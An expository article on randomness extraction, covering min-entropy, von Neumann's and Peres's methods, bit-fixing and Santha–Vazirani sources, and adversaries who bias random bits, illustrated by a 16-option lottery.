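# Extracting usable randomness from partially adversarial sources

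## What it means to extract randomness, and how randomness is measured

Randomness extraction, a field of theoretical computer science and cryptography, studies how to turn imperfect random bits into bits that behave almost like fair and independent coin tosses. The original bits may be biased, depend on each other or be influenced by someone who wants a particular result. For example, suppose an institution wants to pick one of 16 approved options, numbered 0 to 15, at random. It obtains four bits, called the selection seed, and reads them as a binary number, so 0000 picks option 0 and 1111 picks option 15. If the bits are fair and independent, each option wins with probability 1/16, or 6.25%. But suppose a party that prefers one of the options can influence part of the seed. If it fixes the first bit at 0 and the other three bits remain fair and independent, options 8 to 15 can no longer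 win, and each of the other eight wins with probability 12.5%.

Random bits can be flawed even when no adversary has tampered with them. Computers collect them from electromagnetic noise, the duration of disk operations or the rhythm of a user's keystrokes, to use the examples in Shaltiel's *An introduction to randomness extractors*. Such measurements are hard to predict, but they are not the fair coin tosses that randomized algorithms and cryptographic protocols assume.

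### Sources, distance and extractors

A source is a probability distribution over bit strings, from which the user gets one string. A user who receives 0110 cannot tell from it whether the first bit was fair or biased towards 0. The builder of a device does not fully know its distribution either, since, as Shaltiel points out, the device's environment may change. So the usual aim is a method that works for a whole family of sources.

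Judging such a method requires a measure of how far a source is from uniform, the distribution in which all strings are equally likely. The standard measure is statistical distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they give to each string. For example, a selection seed might have a first bit that is 0 with probability 0.6, followed by three fair bits. Eight strings then have probability 0.075 and eight have 0.05. Each differs from the uniform probability of 0.0625 by 0.0125, so the statistical distance is half of 16 × 0.0125, or 0.1. The event "one of the options 0 to 7 wins" attains this difference, because it has probability 0.6 instead of 0.5.

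If a seed used to select one of 16 options is within 0.01 of uniform, no option wins with probability above 7.25%, and no group of eight wins with probability above 51%. Later processing of the bits cannot increase the distance, as Chung notes in *A Journey of Randomness Extractors*, a set of lecture slides. The bound also holds against an observer with unlimited computing power, as Chattopadhyay (2022) notes in *Recent Advances in Randomness Extraction*. But the guarantee is additive, so it is weak for rare events. In a lottery over 2^20 options, about a million, a distance of 0.01 still allows one option to win 1% of the time, some ten thousand times its fair share.

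An extractor for a class of sources is a function from n-bit strings to m-bit strings whose output is within statistical distance ε of uniform for every source in the class. The number ε is the error. For example, let the class contain all pairs of independent bits in which each bit is 1 with probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and let the function output their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when they differ. Neither output value has probability above 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, so XOR is an extractor for this class with error 0.02. The institution could collect eight independent bits of this quality and XOR them in pairs. No option would then win with probability above 0.52^4, about 7.3%, compared with 0.6^4, about 13%, for four raw bits.

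The same function fails completely on the class of sources in which the second bit of every pair is a copy of the first, because all the XORs are then 0 and option 0 always wins. An error figure is meaningful only for a specified class of sources, and most of the practical risk is that the real bits don't belong to that class.

XOR is a deterministic extractor, meaning that its only random input is a sample from one source. A seeded extractor also takes an extractor seed, a short string of uniform bits independent of the source. Papers usually call this input just the "seed", but it is different from the selection seed. In the lottery, the extractor seed and a long weak string would go into the function, and the selection seed would come out. Dodis and Yu (2012), in *Overcoming Weak Expectations*, recall that non-trivial extraction is impossible when the source may depend on the extractor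 seed, so a party who shapes the weak string must not know the extractor seed beforehand.

### Min-entropy, and why Shannon entropy misleads

Shaltiel shows that a function can turn a source into exactly m uniform bits only if no string of the source has probability above 2^−m. Each output must have probability 2^−m, and the output for the source's most likely string is at least as likely as the string itself. If the output only needs to be within ε of uniform, the source must at least be within ε of a distribution that meets this condition.

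The relevant measure is therefore min-entropy, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability of the most likely string. Four fair bits have min-entropy 4. If the first bit is stuck at 0, the most likely string has probability 1/8, and the min-entropy is 3. A min-entropy of k means that the best single guess at the string is right with probability 2^−k. Min-entropy has been the most common measure of a weak source since 1988 work by Benny Chor and Oded Goldreich, according to *Nearly-Linear Time Seeded Extractors with Short Seeds* (2024). Extracting m uniform bits requires a min-entropy of at least m, but this is not sufficient, because no single deterministic extractor works for all sources of high min-entropy.

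Readers familiar with entropy probably know Shannon's version, the average of log2(1/p) over all strings, where p is the probability of the string. Bun (2022), in *Lecture Notes 12*, describes log2(1/p) as a measure of how surprising a string is, so Shannon entropy is the average surprise and min-entropy is the smallest. Min-entropy is never larger than Shannon entropy, and the two are equal when all possible strings are equally likely.

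Shannon entropy is an average, so it can be high even when one string is very likely. Chung's example is a source that gives the all-zero string half the time and a uniform string otherwise. For strings of 100 bits, its Shannon entropy is about 51 bits, well above the four that a lottery might need. But the all-zero string comes up slightly more than half the time, and any fixed function the institution applies will map it to the same option every time, so that option is chosen more than half the time. The min-entropy of this source is just under 1 bit.

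A short extractor seed does not solve the problem either. Suppose the seed has 10 bits and the output should have 20. On the all-zero string, the extractor can produce at most 1,024 different outputs, so at least half of the total probability sits on about a thousandth of the output strings. *Notes for Lecture 17* (Trevisan and Roch, 2005) applies this argument to a more extreme source, which outputs the all-zero string with probability 1 − 2^−100 and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other strings. Its Shannon entropy still grows in proportion to the string's length, but the constant of proportionality is about 2^−100, so at any practical length the Shannon entropy is tiny too. Chung's source is therefore the better warning for practice.

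Shannon entropy is a valid measure. Loosely, as Shaltiel puts it, it describes what one gets on average from many independent samples, while an extractor has to work with one. An institution that holds a lottery once also has only one sample.

The following table applies the measures to five sources for the four-bit selection seed.

| Source | Likeliest option wins | Distance from uniform | Shannon entropy | Min-entropy |
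|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four fair bits | 6.25% | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| First bit 0 with probability 0.6, the rest fair | 7.5% | 0.10 | 3.97 | 3.74 |
| Each bit independently 0 with probability 0.6 | 13.0% | 0.16 | 3.88 | 2.95 |
| First bit always 0, the rest fair | 12.5% | 0.50 | 3 | 3 |
| 0000 half the time, otherwise uniform | 53.1% | 0.47 | 2.83 | 0.91 |

The last two rows have similar Shannon entropies, and the last is slightly closer to uniform by statistical distance, but its most likely option wins more than four times as often as the other row's. Min-entropy also misses some differences. The third and fourth rows have almost the same min-entropy, but half of the options can never win when the first bit is stuck at 0, while every option can still win with four leaning bits.

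### (n,k)-sources, deficiency and the 2^d rule

An (n,k)-source is a source of n-bit strings with min-entropy at least k, which means that no string has probability above 2^−k. Two common measures derived from min-entropy are the entropy rate, which is the min-entropy divided by n, and the entropy deficiency d, which is n minus the min-entropy. *On the Existence of Seedless Condensers* (2023) calls the deficiency the entropy gap. One source can have both a higher rate and a larger deficiency than another. For example, a 1,000-bit string with 990 bits of min-entropy has a rate of 0.99 and a deficiency of 10, while a 4-bit selection seed with one stuck bit has a rate of 0.75 and a deficiency of 1.

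The standard example of an (n,k)-source is a flat source, which is uniform on some set of 2^k strings. The designer of the extractor knows the size of the set but not its members. For a four-bit selection seed with min-entropy 3, there are 12,870 possible sets of eight strings. Flat sources matter because every (n,k)-source is a mixture of them when 2^k is a whole number. *Extractors and Pseudorandom Generators* (2001) notes that this fact is implicit in the 1988 work of Chor and Goldreich. For example, a two-bit source that gives 00 with probability 1/2 and 01 and 10 with probability 1/4 each has min-entropy 1. Tossing a fair coin to choose between {00, 01} and {00, 10}, then drawing uniformly from the chosen set, produces the same distribution. A function that has error at most ε on every flat source with min-entropy k therefore has error at most ε on every (n,k)-source, so it is enough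 to prove the bound for flat sources.

Deficiency also limits the damage when someone uses a weak source as it is, without any extractor. If an event has probability p under uniform bits, it has probability at most 2^d × p under a source with deficiency d. The proof takes three lines:

1. With deficiency d, every n-bit string has probability at most 2^−(n−d), which equals 2^d × 2^−n.
2. An event that consists of N strings thus has probability at most N × 2^d × 2^−n.
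3. Under uniform bits the same event has probability p = N × 2^−n, so the bound in line 2 is 2^d × p.

With one stuck bit, d is 1 and no option can win with more than twice its fair probability. The lottery at the start reached this limit, so the bound is tight. Dodis, in *Key Derivation Without Entropy Waste*, applies the same factor of two to digital signatures: if the first bit of an otherwise random key is always 0, a forger's chance of success at most doubles. The proof holds regardless of which strings the source favours or who arranged the bias.

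Dodis and Yu prove the rule more generally, for the average of any quantity that is never negative. If the 16 options have values that average 10 under a fair draw, the average under a deficiency of 1 is at most 20. If a source is within statistical distance ε of some source with deficiency d, the event has probability at most 2^d × p + ε. For a single option with d = 1 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 13.5%.

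The rule is most useful for rare events. A randomized algorithm that errs once in a million runs on fair bits will err at most about once in a thousand on a source with deficiency 10. For an event with probability 1/2, however, a deficiency of 1 already raises the bound to 1, which rules out nothing. Dodis and Yu illustrate this with the one-time pad, a cipher that XORs each bit of a message with a bit of a secret key. With a uniform key it is perfectly secure. If the first key bit is always 0, the first bit of the message is sent unencrypted, and an eavesdropper can distinguish any two messages that differ in that bit. The eavesdropper's advantage over a blind guess is positive for some keys and negative for others, and under a uniform key these cancel to zero. The rule doesn't apply to quantities that can be negative. Applied here, with a deficiency of 1, it would wrongly bound the advantage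 at twice zero.

### Four ways for bits to be bad

Min-entropy depends only on the likeliest string, and the process behind the bits can take several forms:

- Independent bias: each bit is a separate toss of a coin that may lean to one side, and earlier results carry no information about later ones.
- Bits fixed in advance: some bits are fair, and a fault or a party set the others without knowledge of the fair ones. This is a bit-fixing source.
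- Bias that depends on the past: in a Santha–Vazirani source each bit, given all earlier ones, is 1 with a probability between (1−δ)/2 and (1+δ)/2, and the lean may change from bit to bit.
- Control after seeing the rest: a party sets its bits last, with all the others in view. This is last-mover control.

Two of these processes can leave the same min-entropy. If a party fixes the last bit of a four-bit selection seed at 0 in advance, the seed has three bits of min-entropy, and only even-numbered options can win. If the party instead sets the last bit after seeing the first three, the min-entropy is still exactly three bits, but the party can choose between the two neighbouring options that the first three bits have selected.

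## 1951 to 1985: Coins with an unknown bias and strings with some fixed bits

Independent bias is the easiest of these defects to repair, and the repair can be exact. In 1951 the mathematician John von Neumann, in *Various Techniques Used in Connection With Random Digits*, discussed how to supply a fast computer with random digits from a physical process. One difficulty is that the user never quite knows the probability of the physical event. Von Neumann remarked that it is probably easier to make two successive coin tosses independent than to make the coin exactly fair, and he gave a method for any coin with independent tosses:

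1. Toss the coin twice.
2. If the tosses agree, reject both and return to step 1.
3. If they differ, output the first toss.

Let p be the probability of heads and q = 1 − p the probability of tails. Heads then tails has probability p × q, and tails then heads has probability q × p. These are equal for every p, so when the two tosses differ, each order has probability exactly 1/2. Separate pairs share no tosses, so the output bits are also independent. The error is zero, and the user doesn't need to know p.

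Von Neumann's method needs many tosses. If a coin shows heads 70% of the time, the results HH, HT, TH and TT have probabilities 0.49, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.09. Only HT and TH yield a bit, so a pair yields one with probability 0.42, or 0.21 bits per toss. Even a fair coin yields only 0.25 bits per toss. The Shannon entropy of the 70% coin is 0.88 bits per toss, and Pae (2018), in *Peres-Style Recursive Algorithms*, recalls that no exact method can produce more than this on average. Von Neumann's method therefore wastes about three quarters of the available randomness. The lottery's four-bit selection seed takes about 19 tosses on average, with no upper limit. After 40 tosses there is still a 1% chance of having fewer than four bits, so an institution with a deadline needs a rule for that case.

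### Recovering the rejected tosses

Much of the waste comes from looking at only two tosses at a time. The strings HHTT and TTHH are equally likely, but von Neumann's method gets nothing from either. Peter Elias used this kind of symmetry in 1972, and *Efficient Generation of Random Bits from Finite State Markov Chains* (Zhou and Bruck, 2010) works through his scheme for blocks of four tosses. All blocks with the same number of heads are equally likely. Four blocks have exactly one tail, so they can stand for 00, 01, 10 and 11. Of the six blocks with two tails, four stand for the same two-bit strings and the other two stand for 0 and 1. The four blocks with three tails also give two bits each, and only HHHH and TTTT give nothing. With the 70% coin, a block yields 1.42 bits on average, or 0.35 per toss. Longer blocks come closer to the Shannon limit, but each block length needs its own assignment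 of outputs.

In *Iterating Von Neumann's Procedure for Extracting Random Bits*, Peres (1992) applied von Neumann's method again to the information it discards, namely which pairs agreed and what the agreeing pairs showed. For example, in the eight tosses HH TT HT HH, von Neumann's method outputs one bit, from the third pair. The pattern of agreement is same, same, different, same, which behaves like four tosses of another biased coin. Its first two entries match and give nothing, but the last two differ and give a second bit. The agreeing pairs showed H, T and H, and the first two of these give a third bit. Further rounds repeat the process on the information discarded from these two sequences.

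Pae gives a formula for the yield. If r_v(p) is the number of bits per toss after v rounds, with r_0 = 0, then

r_v(p) = pq + ½ r_(v−1)(p² + q²) + ½ (p² + q²) r_(v−1)(p² / (p² + q²)).

The three terms come from the differing pairs, the pattern of agreement and the values of the agreeing pairs. For the 70% coin and two rounds, they are 0.21, 0.12 and 0.04. The combined output is still exactly fair, though this is less obvious because the lengths of the three sequences depend on each other. Pae's proof, like Elias's scheme, uses the fact that strings with equal numbers of heads are equally likely. These strings correspond one to one to all combinations of three shorter strings with fixed numbers of each symbol.

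| Method, for a coin with 70% heads | Output bits per toss |
|---|---|
| Von Neumann | 0.21 |
| Elias, blocks of four | 0.35 |
| Peres, two rounds | 0.37 |
| Peres, three rounds | 0.49 |
| Shannon limit | 0.88 |

The limit here is Shannon entropy rather than the min-entropy that limits the extractors of the previous section. This coin has a min-entropy of only 0.51 bits per toss, but that limit applies to outputs of fixed length, and these methods let the length vary. The most likely string, all heads, yields no output, so it doesn't make any particular output too likely.

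### Tosses that depend on the last result

In 1986 Manuel Blum, in *Independent unbiased coin flips from a correlated biased source*, relaxed the assumption that tosses are independent. He considered Markov chains, processes whose next state depends only on the present one, such as a coin whose chance of heads depends only on the last toss. His idea was to treat the moves out of each state as tosses of a separate coin and apply von Neumann's trick to each.

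Blum warned that the timing of the output is crucial. Consider a chain with states A and B that starts in A and, at each step, stays or switches with probability 1/2 each. The eight possible paths of four states are equally likely. On AABA and AABB, the first two steps from A are "stay, leave". On ABAA they are "leave, stay". A user who reads four states and outputs a bit whenever the first two steps from A differ will get one value twice as often as the other, because a chain that leaves A first may not return in time to take its second step from A. In Blum's version, the user outputs the bit only when the chain is back in A. AABB then gives no output yet, and the two values are equally likely. This example simplifies one by Zhou and Bruck, who also replaced von Neumann's trick with Elias's scheme and so reached the Shannon limit for every finite Markov chain.

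### XOR of independent bits

Von Neumann's method also requires both tosses in a pair to have the same bias. If the first toss shows heads with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.6, HT has probability 0.28 and TH has probability 0.18, so the output is heads 61% of the time. XOR does not require equal biases. A bit has bias δ if its two values have probabilities (1+δ)/2 and (1−δ)/2, so the first toss has bias 0.4. The XOR of n independent bits with bias δ has bias δ^n.

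The proof represents the bit 0 as +1 and the bit 1 as −1. XOR then becomes multiplication, because the product is −1 exactly when an odd number of the bits are 1. The average of a single bit is its probability of being 0 minus its probability of being 1, which is δ or −δ. Because the bits are independent, the average of their product is the product of their averages. The XOR therefore has an average of δ^n or −δ^n, so its bias is δ^n.

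With δ = 0.4 and n = 10, the bias is about 0.0001, and the likelier value has probability 0.50005. An institution choosing among 16 options could toss the 70% coin 40 times and XOR the results in four groups of ten. No option would then win with probability above 6.253%, compared with the fair 6.25%. Von Neumann's method gives exactly fair bits from the same coin, but 40 tosses may not be enough to produce four of them, while XOR always produces four bits with a slight bias.

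If the bits have different biases, the bias of their XOR is the product of those biases. One fair bit has bias 0, so it makes the XOR fair however biased the others are. This all assumes that the bits are independent. If a bit's bias can depend on earlier bits, the biases no longer multiply.

### Bit-fixing sources and resilient functions

In 1985 Chor, Goldreich and colleagues studied bit-fixing sources in *The Bit Extraction Problem or t-Resilient Functions*. In their model, an adversary who knows the extraction function sets t of the n input bits, and the rest are random. Shaltiel gives a cryptographic use. Suppose two people share a random key and learn that an eavesdropper has read half of its bits, but they don't know which half. To the eavesdropper, the key is a bit-fixing source. If they both apply the same extractor for such sources, they get a shorter key that looks almost uniform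 to the eavesdropper.

XOR extracts one perfect bit if at least one input bit is good. Flipping the good bit flips the result, whatever the other bits are, so both results have probability 1/2. The same method works for a lottery in which ten institutions each submit a four-bit seed and the seeds are XORed position by position. The resulting selection seed is uniform even if nine institutions collude, provided that the tenth submits uniform bits and the other nine choose theirs without knowing them.

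It is harder to get several output bits when the adversary can pick any positions. Consider three input bits and the two outputs x1 XOR x2 and x2 XOR x3. Both outputs are perfect if the adversary fixes any one input at a constant c. For the proof, choose any target values a and b for the two outputs and solve for the free inputs:

- With x1 = c, the first output requires x2 = a XOR c, and the second then requires x3 = b XOR x2.
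- With x2 = c, the outputs require x1 = a XOR c and x3 = b XOR c.
- With x3 = c, the second output requires x2 = b XOR c, and the first then requires x1 = a XOR x2.

In each case exactly one of the four settings of the free inputs produces the target. The free inputs are uniform, so each of the four possible outputs has probability 1/4.

A function from n bits to m bits is t-resilient if its output is exactly uniform whenever an adversary fixes any t inputs at any values and the other inputs are uniform. The function above is 1-resilient, and the XOR of n bits is (n−1)-resilient. If every output is an XOR of inputs, the function is t-resilient exactly when the XOR of every non-empty set of outputs depends on at least t+1 inputs. If one of these XORs depended on t or fewer inputs, the adversary could fix its value by fixing those inputs.

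This test yields a function that computes the four-bit selection seed from fifteen input bits, numbered 1 to 15 in four-digit binary. The first output is the XOR of all inputs whose number has a 1 in the first digit, and the other three outputs use the remaining digits in the same way. The XOR of any non-empty set of outputs depends on exactly eight inputs, so the selection is exactly fair even if the adversary fixes any seven of the fifteen bits.

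No function can do better with fifteen inputs. Friedman (1992) proved in *On the bit extraction problem* that an exact extractor with n input bits and c possible outputs needs k good bits, where (k−1)/n is at least (c/2−1)/(c−1). For two output bits, c is 4 and the lower bound on (k−1)/n is 1/3. For four output bits, it is 7/15, so at least eight of fifteen inputs must be good. If the two output bits are XORs of inputs, each input appears in at most two of the three combinations (each output and their XOR). Some combination therefore depends on at most two thirds of the inputs, and an adversary who can fix that many controls it.

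When the adversary fixes only a few bits, a function can extract most of the randomness in the others. Chor and colleagues showed how to extract roughly n − t log2(n/t) exactly uniform bits from n input bits, t of them fixed, and proved that no function can extract more than roughly n − (t/2) log2(n/t). With 1,024 input bits and 16 fixed, the method extracts about 928 bits and the upper limit is about 976.

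### Extraction from a small share of good bits

An extractor does not need a third or more of the bits to be good if its output may have a small error. According to *Bit-Fixing Extractors for Almost-Logarithmic Entropy* (Doron and Fridman, 2025), Jesse Kamp and David Zuckerman built the first extractor that needs less than a constant fraction of good bits. It needs slightly more than the square root of n good bits in a string of n, or about a thousand in a million. In 2009 Anup Rao reduced the requirement to a power of log n, with a low error and an output almost as long as the number of good bits.

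Doron and Fridman need only k ≥ log n × (log log n)^c good bits, for some constant c. Their extractor also outputs almost k bits, and its error is 2^(−(k/log n)^β) for some constant β between 0 and 1. It works in four steps:

1. Compress the n-bit string to about k log n bits without losing min-entropy, by XORing its bits in patterns from an error-correcting code.
2. Separately compress the original string to a small fraction of k bits that still have min-entropy of about k/log n.
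3. Apply a condenser, a function that raises the entropy rate of a source without making it fully uniform, to the result of step 2.
4. Use the condenser's output as the extractor seed for a seeded extractor, and apply that extractor to the result of step 1.

The extractor seed is supposed to be independent of the source, but in step 4 both come from the same string. Doron and Fridman get around this with linearity. Both compressions only XOR bits together, and so does the seeded extractor once its seed is fixed. The source therefore splits into two independent parts whose XOR is the original string, and one part alone determines the extractor seed. Because the string from step 2 is so short, the other part retains almost all of the min-entropy, enough for the seeded extractor to work.

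The theorem doesn't give values for c and β, so an institution can't use it to work out how many bits to collect. A counting argument shows that extractors exist for roughly log n + 2 log(1/ε) good bits, or about 33 in a string of a million bits for an error of 0.01, but it doesn't provide an efficient one. Extractors also exist for still fewer good bits, but their outputs are very short. *On Extractors and Exposure-Resilient Functions for Sublogarithmic Entropy* (Reshef and Vadhan, 2010) simplifies a construction that produces on the order of log k bits from k good ones, and proves that a large class of algorithms with limited memory cannot produce more when k is below the order of log n.

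### When the assumptions fail

Von Neumann's method and the XOR rule both need independent bits. Suppose a device starts with a fair toss and then strictly alternates, so it produces either HTHTHTHT or THTHTHTH. Each toss is fair on its own, but von Neumann's method outputs HHHH from the first string and TTTT from the second. With 0 for heads and 1 for tails, the lottery can only pick option 0 or option 15.

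Bit-fixing extractors work even when some bits are worthless, but only if whoever sets those bits does not know the good ones. Suppose fourteen inputs to the fifteen-bit function are fair, and a party sets input 15 after seeing them. Because 15 is 1111 in binary, changing this input flips all four outputs, which swaps options 5 and 10. The party can therefore get option 5 whenever the other fourteen bits leave a choice between those two options, which happens with probability 12.5%. If the party had to set the bit in advance, the probability of option 5 would be 6.25%, and it would stay the same even if the party fixed seven bits in advance.

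## 1984 to 1988: Santha–Vazirani sources and the proof that no fixed function works

Von Neumann's method and the XOR rule both fail when a bit's bias can depend on earlier bits. In 1984, Miklos Santha and Umesh Vazirani studied a source of this kind, now called a Santha–Vazirani source, in which each bit's probability of being 1 stays between (1−δ)/2 and (1+δ)/2, whatever the earlier bits were. Here δ is the source's bias. With δ = 0.2, every bit has between a 40% and a 60% chance of being 1. Santha and Vazirani proved that no fixed function can turn such a sequence, however long, into a single bit that is guaranteed to be fairer than the sequence's first bit.

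### The adversary and the guaranteed min-entropy

*Deterministic Randomness Extraction from Generalized and Distributed Santha-Vazirani Sources* (Beigi, Etesami and Gohari, 2014) describes the source as an adversary with two coins. For δ = 0.2, one coin shows heads 60% of the time and the other 40%. Before each toss, the adversary looks at all earlier results and picks a coin. The adversary can't see future tosses or determine the result of any toss.

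The Windows on Theory blog post *Correlations and Bias in Deterministic Extraction* gives an equivalent description. Each bit is fair with probability 1−δ, and with probability δ the adversary sets it after seeing the earlier bits. With δ = 0.2, the adversary sets one bit in five on average, but can't choose which ones. If it sets all of those to 1, each bit is 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6, as with the first coin. A computer virus that interferes with some of a machine's random bits as the machine generates them would fit this description.

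Such a source has min-entropy of at least n × log2(2/(1+δ)), because the probability of any n-bit string is a product of n factors, each at most (1+δ)/2. For δ = 0.2, this bound is about 737 bits for a 1,000-bit string. An adversary who always tosses the same maximally biased coin produces exactly this amount, so no better guarantee is possible.

### Three attempts to get a fair bit

Santha and Vazirani proved that for every function from n bits to one bit, some source with bias δ gives the output a bias of at least δ. Outputting just the first bit guarantees a bias of at most δ, so no function can guarantee less. Three natural candidate functions, with δ = 0.2, show how an adversary biases the output.

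XOR would remove almost all the bias if the bits were independent, but an adversary can wait for the last bit. The adversary then knows the XOR of the other bits, works out which value of the last bit gives the desired output, and picks the coin that leans towards that value. The desired output then has probability 0.6, no matter how many bits are XORed.

A majority vote is worse, and becomes less fair as more bits are collected, because the adversary can bias every bit in the same direction. If each of the three bits is 1 with probability 0.6, the majority is 1 with probability 0.6^3 + 3 × 0.6^2 × 0.4 = 0.648. With 101 bits, the expected number of ones is about 61, and the majority is 1 with probability 0.98.

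Von Neumann's method also does worse than reading the first bit. The adversary can use the coin that favours heads for the first toss of each pair and the one that favours tails for the second. This gives heads-tails a probability of 0.36 and tails-heads only 0.16, so the method outputs heads 69% of the time. This matters in practice because, according to *Deterministic Extractors For Small-Space Sources* (Kamp, Rao and colleagues, 2010), Intel's random number generator uses von Neumann's method as one of its components.

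The table gives the probability of the likelier output value when δ = 0.2.

| Method | Each bit independently 1 with probability 0.6 | Adversary picks a coin for each bit |
|---|---|---|
| Read the first bit | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| XOR of three bits | 0.504 | 0.6 |
| Von Neumann's method | 0.5 | 0.692 |
| Majority of three bits | 0.648 | 0.648 |
| Majority of 101 bits | 0.98 | 0.98 |

### The proof

Santha and Vazirani proved their theorem by induction on the number of bits. Omer Reingold, Salil Vadhan and Avi Wigderson later found a much shorter proof, which appears in Windows on Theory's *No Deterministic Extraction from Santha-Vazirani Sources* (2012). Let f be any function from n bits to one bit. The proof constructs a source that defeats it:

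1. There are 2^n input strings and two possible outputs, so f gives the same output on at least half of the strings. Call this output σ, and choose a set S of exactly 2^(n−1) strings on which f outputs σ.
2. Give every string in S the probability (1+δ)/2^n and every other string the probability (1−δ)/2^n. Half of the strings are in S, so the probabilities add up to 1.
3. Check the condition on each bit. If all bits except the i-th are known, only two strings are possible. When both are in S or both are outside it, they are equally likely and the i-th bit is fair. When only one is in S, it has probability (1+δ)/((1+δ)+(1−δ)) = (1+δ)/2. The i-th bit is therefore 1 with a probability between (1−δ)/2 and (1+δ)/2 given all the other bits. Its probability given only the earlier bits is an average of such values, so it lies in the same range.
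4. Add up the probability of S. It is 2^(n−1) × (1+δ)/2^n = (1+δ)/2, and f outputs σ on all of S. The output therefore has a bias of at least δ.

For the XOR of two bits and δ = 0.2, S can be {00, 11}. These two strings have probability 0.3 each, and 01 and 10 have probability 0.2 each. The first bit is fair, and the second equals the first with probability 0.6, so the XOR is 0 with probability 0.6.

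The proof shows that no fixed function works even for a narrower class of sources than the theorem requires. In step 3, each bit has bias at most δ even given all the other bits, including later ones, so the result still holds if every source must meet this stronger condition.

The source also has almost full min-entropy. Its most likely strings have probability (1+δ)/2^n, so its min-entropy is only log2(1+δ) bits below the maximum of n, or 0.26 bits for δ = 0.2. A 1,000-bit string from it has 999.74 bits of min-entropy, yet f still outputs σ at least 60% of the time. The function fails because the source slightly favors strings that f maps to σ, not because the source lacks randomness.

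### What the adversary can force on a lottery

A lottery over 16 options needs four output bits, and it has a similar limit. Of all the sets that contain a given share of the n-bit strings, the adversary has the least power over the set of strings that fall below a threshold when read as binary numbers. Santha and Vazirani relied on this fact, and Beigi and colleagues prove an inequality that the original paper used without proof. For a share of one half, the set consists of the strings that start with 0. For one sixteenth, it consists of those that start with 0000, and the adversary can produce one of them with probability ((1+δ)/2)^4.

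Any function that maps n bits to 16 options sends at least a sixteenth of the strings to some option. With δ = 0.2, the adversary can therefore make that option win with probability at least 0.6^4, about 13%, however many bits the institution collects. If the institution uses four raw bits as its selection seed, no option wins with probability above 0.6^4. So no fixed function gives a better guarantee than the raw bits.

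### An attack that an adversary can carry out

The short proof shows that a bad source exists, but not that an adversary could produce it in practice. To generate its bits one by one, the adversary must know how many strings in S begin with each prefix, and counting them may take about 2^n evaluations if the function is complicated. Austrin, Chung and colleagues (2014), in *On the Impossibility of Cryptography with Tamperable Randomness*, proved a version of the theorem for an adversary with limited computing power and used it to attack encryption and other cryptographic protocols.

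Their adversary gets to choose each bit with probability δ, as described above. Each time, it completes the string at random many times to estimate the average output if the next bit is 0 and if it is 1, then picks the bit with the higher estimate. Let the function's outputs be −1 and +1, and let μ be its average on fair bits. The attack raises the average to at least μ + δ(1 − |μ| − ε), where ε is a small allowance for error in the estimates. It runs in time polynomial in n/ε. If the function is balanced, μ is 0 and the output's bias is almost δ. An adversary who can evaluate the function can therefore achieve essentially the bias in the theorem.

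Austrin and colleagues used Fourier analysis, which writes a function as a sum of XORs of its inputs. When the estimates are exact, so that ε = 0, induction on the number of remaining bits also proves the bound. If no bits remain, the output is fixed at −1 or +1, so |μ| = 1 and the bound is simply μ. Otherwise, let μ0 and μ1 be the averages on fair bits after a next bit of 0 and of 1, and suppose that μ0 is at least as large as μ1. The adversary then gets a 0 with probability (1+δ)/2. If the bound holds for the remaining bits, the attack achieves an average of at least

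μ + δ(μ0 − μ1)/2 + δ(1 − w), where w = |μ0|(1+δ)/2 + |μ1|(1−δ)/2.

Since w is a weighted average of |μ0| and |μ1|, it is at most the larger of them. Because μ = (μ0 + μ1)/2, the larger one equals (μ0 − μ1)/2 + |μ|. Substituting this for w gives the bound μ + δ(1 − |μ|).

The Fourier method also works for functions with values between −1 and 1, such as the adversary's payoff from the winning option. For these functions, picking the bit with the higher average payoff at each step can fail. Suppose the payoff is always 0.01 if the first bit is 0, but is either −1 or +1, with an average of −0.01, if the first bit is 1. The greedy adversary chooses 0 and gets 0.01, but after a 1, later tampering with δ = 0.2 could raise the average payoff to at least 0.188.

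For such functions, Austrin and colleagues use a less greedy attack. The adversary draws the current bit and all later ones at random and computes the resulting payoff y. It keeps the drawn value of the current bit with probability (1+y)/2 and flips it otherwise. This needs one evaluation of the function per bit and raises the average payoff by at least δ/5 times the payoff's variance. With δ = 0.2 and 16 options whose payoffs are evenly spaced from −1 to 1, the guaranteed gain is only 0.015, but if the lottery uses four raw bits and numbers the options in order of increasing payoff, pushing every bit towards 1 gains 0.2. Austrin and colleagues note that they did not try to optimize the factor of 1/5.

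### Sources with one missing bit of min-entropy

A Santha–Vazirani source limits the bias of every bit, but if the only guarantee is high min-entropy, a function can fail completely. In 1988 Chor and Goldreich proved that every function from n bits to one bit is constant on some source with min-entropy at least n−1.

Bun gives a short proof. The function has the same output on at least 2^(n−1) strings. A source that is uniform on these strings gives each a probability of at most 2^−(n−1), so its min-entropy is at least n−1, yet the function's output is constant. The result also follows from the construction of Reingold, Vadhan and Wigderson, because setting δ = 1 gives all the probability to S.

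For XOR, the bad source is uniform on the n-bit strings with an even number of ones. Any n−1 of its bits are fair and independent, but the XOR of all n is always 0.

The argument extends to the lottery. A function from 1,000 bits to 16 options sends at least 2^996 strings to one of the options. A source uniform on those strings has min-entropy of at least 996 bits, yet the function always maps its output to that option. An institution therefore can't make a fixed function safe just by requiring high min-entropy.

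### Why the bits are still useful

In both results, the bad source depends on the function, so neither result provides a single source that defeats every function. Almost every function works on any particular source with enough min-entropy. For example, suppose a source is uniform on 2^20 strings and a fair coin toss decides the function's output on each string. The output will be 1 on between 49.75% and 50.25% of these strings for all but about one in three million functions chosen this way. But the user doesn't know which source the bits will come from, and for any function chosen beforehand some source is bad.

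How much this matters in practice depends on what influences the bits. There is no particular reason to expect a noisy circuit to favor strings with an even number of ones, although an unexamined physical correlation could produce a similar bias. An adversary who knows the function could create such a bias deliberately, and the attack by Austrin and colleagues requires only the ability to evaluate the function. If the institution instead picks the function at random after the bits are fixed, the adversary cannot tailor the bits to it. This random choice is an extractor seed, and a seed of constant length is enough for Santha–Vazirani sources.

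The weak bits are still useful for tasks that don't require near-uniform output. For example, randomized algorithms can run on them with some extra work. For the source in the short proof, the 2^d rule limits the probability of every event to 1+δ times its fair probability. With δ = 0.2, an event with a fair probability of one in a million has a probability of at most 1.2 in a million.

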